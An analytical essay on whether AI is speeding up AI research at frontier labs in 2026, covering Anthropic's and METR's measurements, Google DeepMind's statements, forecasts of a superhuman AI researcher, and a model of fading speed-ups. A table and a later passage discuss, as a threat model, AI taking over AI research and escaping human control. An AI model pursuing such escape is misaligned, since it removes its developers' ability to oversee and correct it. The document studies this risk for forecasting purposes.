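In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways for the public to track how much AI contributes to building its successors. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude models investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from none to full autonomy.

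By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

The rise is striking, though Anthropic's own models did the rating. The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of speed, because a company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and move no faster if people still did the tasks that held up the rest.

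#### METR's estimate

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the pace more directly. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work inside the company, including about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

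Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. In the table, that share applies to the extra speed, so the speedup attributed to AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7.

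| Way of measuring the pace | Overall speed-up | Speed-up due to AI, if it caused 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result among METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Highest result among the alternatives | 2.9 | 2.5 |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

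The 80 percent is the least certain number in the calculation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Outsiders can't check its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

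Public models alone are weaker evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they could fit a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise unchanged progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that METR's November review of public models also found that measurement is getting harder.

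#### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company credited Argon's unusually strong results to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

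*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that a few weeks later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing abilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026).

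Both statements can be true. AI that tunes settings and finds bugs can help a company release more models without making its best model improve any faster. The speed-up could also have come after the period the October report covered. For now, the best evidence of a large research speed-up comes from one company, and an interview about a run of product launches doesn't add much to it.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

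The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, its members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. They define this as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

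Their main evidence is METR's assessment, from which they calculate that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even with their most aggressive settings, they had estimated less than a 4 percent chance of that speedup by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Full model, limited to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
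| Extend the recent trend in research judgement, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each gain in ability speeds up research | July to December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much work AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The second method matters most for questions of persistence, because it needs the current pace to continue for only part of a year and does not need it to rise. The close agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, since nearly all of them use data from Anthropic. If METR overestimated the role of AI, most of the dates would move later together. The full model also gives a later date when it has to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because that implies slower growth in the speed-up than in most of the runs behind the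 February estimate.

The group's forecasts have changed a lot within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change, with Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, giving a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The whole group then moved to 2027 because of a single report on one company, and another report could lead it to move back.

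### Why the speed-up may have to keep growing

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's abilities depend on how much computing goes into training it and how efficiently its algorithms use that computing, and AI mainly speeds up the work on algorithms. If algorithms and computing had each supplied half of earlier progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

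Better algorithms in turn take both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, ten times the labour gives only about 3.2 times the progress (the square root of ten). Speeding up algorithmic progress two- to threefold therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Months of faster progress have also used up the easier ideas, so Cotra puts the necessary increase today at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

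The staff figure is weak support. In May METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, broad questions and framing, and noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic's measure is also a reason for caution about the tenfold estimate. In August just under a tenth of its research work did not involve even collaboration with AI. If that work took as long as before, the labour speed-up could not be much more than tenfold, even if everything else took no time. But AI abilities improved between August and October, and Anthropic's categories may not reflect hours of work. Still, AI may be causing less of the acceleration than METR guessed, or progress may need less extra labour than Cotra's simple model implies.

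Cotra's last step matters most for how long a speed-up lasts, because it implies that AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. In the research equation, suppose that a laboratory's effective research effort had been growing by 50 percent a year, just enough to keep its algorithms improving steadily. If AI doubled the speed of that progress once and then got no better at research, half the extra speed would be gone after one year, compared with 13.5 years in the earlier example for the whole economy.

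However, AI keeps getting better at research, so each new model could offset some of the slowdown that comes as ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this feedback was still too weak to accelerate progress by itself, though it was getting stronger. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that each gain in ability now speeds up research by more than it used to. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

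### How much fading changes a forecast

Suppose AI doubles the speed of research today, and measure progress in years at the old pace. If the extra speed halves every *H* years, the progress made in *T* years is:

*T* + (*H* ÷ 0.693) × (1 − 2^(−*T*/*H*))

The first term is what would have happened without AI, and the second is the gain from AI. The table compares gains that fade at different rates with a doubling that starts late but lasts.

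| What happens to the doubling | Progress in 3 years | Progress in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| It never happens | 3.0 | 20 |
| It lasts | 6.0 | 40 |
| The extra speed halves every ten years | 5.7 | 31 |
| The extra speed halves every two years | 4.9 | 23 |
| The extra speed halves every year | 4.3 | 21 |
| It starts a year late, then lasts | 5.0 | 39 |
| It starts two years late, then lasts | 4.0 | 38 |

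Halving every ten years is slightly faster than the historical rate for computer chips. Halving every two years is a faster decline than the boosts from steam, electricity or computers showed. Halving every year is roughly the rate in the laboratory example if AI stops improving as a researcher.

Fading at historical rates therefore barely affects a forecast for 2028 but greatly changes one for 2045. If the pace of progress doubled permanently at the end of 2026, a milestone that was four years away at the old pace would arrive at the end of 2028 instead of the end of 2030. If the extra speed halved every ten years, the milestone would arrive about four weeks later than with a permanent doubling, and if it halved every two years, about four and a half months later. A milestone that was 40 years away would arrive in 2046 if the doubling lasted, in about 2054 with slow fading and in about 2064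 with fast fading.

For near dates, how soon a boost starts matters more than how long it lasts. A one-year delay removes a full year of progress within the first three years, more than three times as much as fading over ten years does. Over twenty years, the delay still removes one year, while the fading removes about nine. Historical delays of 35 years or more would rule out an effect on near dates, but METR's evidence suggests that at least one laboratory is already past the delay. Factories near early hydroelectric plants also gained quickly from electricity, decades before the national figures improved.

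In the short run, the size of the speed-up also matters more than slow fading. A lasting speed-up of 1.3 gives 3.9 years of progress in three years, and one of 1.7 gives 5.1. Growth could matter even more, since three years would bring about 13 years of progress if the extra speed doubled every year instead of fading. Anyone forecasting 2028 should therefore spend more effort on estimating the current speed-up, and whether it is rising, than on how long past productivity surges lasted.

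### Which risk scenarios need a lasting boost

Existing models keep their abilities when research slows down. Scenarios that depend on AI reaching some level of ability are therefore much less sensitive to a fading productivity boost than scenarios that depend on years of rapid change.

| Scenario | What it needs | What slow fading would change |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon | A model with enough ability, and access to it | Very little |
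| AI takes over AI research and escapes human control | A speed-up that grows for perhaps one to three years | Little, if the growth comes first |
| One company or country gets far ahead | A speed-up that its rivals lack | It limits how far the lead can grow |
| Companies run many millions of human-level AI workers | About five years of very fast growth in computing | It could delay this by years |
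| AI displaces most workers, and people gradually lose influence | Adoption across most of the economy | It could delay this by decades |
| Explosive economic growth | Feedback that keeps strengthening across the economy | It could prevent this |

The argument from history applies best to the last three scenarios, in which firms have to build data centres, change how they work and find uses for AI in one industry after another. It applies least to misuse, because faster research could produce a dangerous model in 2027 and slower research in 2035 would not remove it, though defenders would have longer to catch up before the next one.

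Loss of control is the hardest case to classify because it depends on how far away a superhuman AI researcher is. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on course to ensure that such a system pursues the goals its developers intend. They also think China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the model itself. A short burst of faster research is enough to reach such a system if it is a year or two away, but not enough on its own if it is much further away. If research speed doubles but the extra speed then halves every year, the total gain never exceeds about 1.4 years of progress.

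#### Time to prepare

If a boost fades, people gain almost no extra time to prepare for dangers that are close. In the example above, slow fading gave them four more weeks before a milestone at the end of 2028. For a danger that would be ten years away at the old pace, a lasting doubling would leave five years to prepare, fading over ten years would leave about five and a half, and fading over two years would leave a little over seven. If the historical pattern holds, governments would therefore gain time mostly for slow changes, such as retraining workers or reforming taxes, where the extra years would be useful.

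#### Spending on computing

Companies commit to data centres years before they know how long a speed-up in research will last. If it faded, customers would have less reason to increase their spending. A company that had borrowed expecting the speed-up to last would then be short of money when it needed more chips to keep up its pace.

Lifland and Kokotajlo expected in February that slower growth in training compute and research staff would slow progress, leaving aside any automation of research. A slump in spending would slow it further. But the chips already installed would remain, and lower prices could let smaller companies or governments train models they could not afford before. A bust could therefore pose a greater risk of misuse than a steady slowdown.

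#### Concentration of power

If a company does research twice as fast as its rivals, its lead grows each year by one year of research at the old pace. If the extra speed halves every ten years, the lead can never exceed 14.4 years. If it halves every two years, the limit is 2.9 years. Rivals that develop the same tools would catch up sooner, and Kavukcuoglu's remarks suggest that Google DeepMind is already doing so.

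A lead of a year or two could still be decisive if it came just as AI became able to replace researchers. Anthropic said in its November securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks the company has already met it. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The first company with AI that can replace researchers would have much more research labour than its rivals, even if progress slowed soon afterwards, because it could run copies of the system on every chip it owned. How much power that gave the company would depend partly on whether it shared or sold the system, and on whether governments could see what was happening in time to respond.
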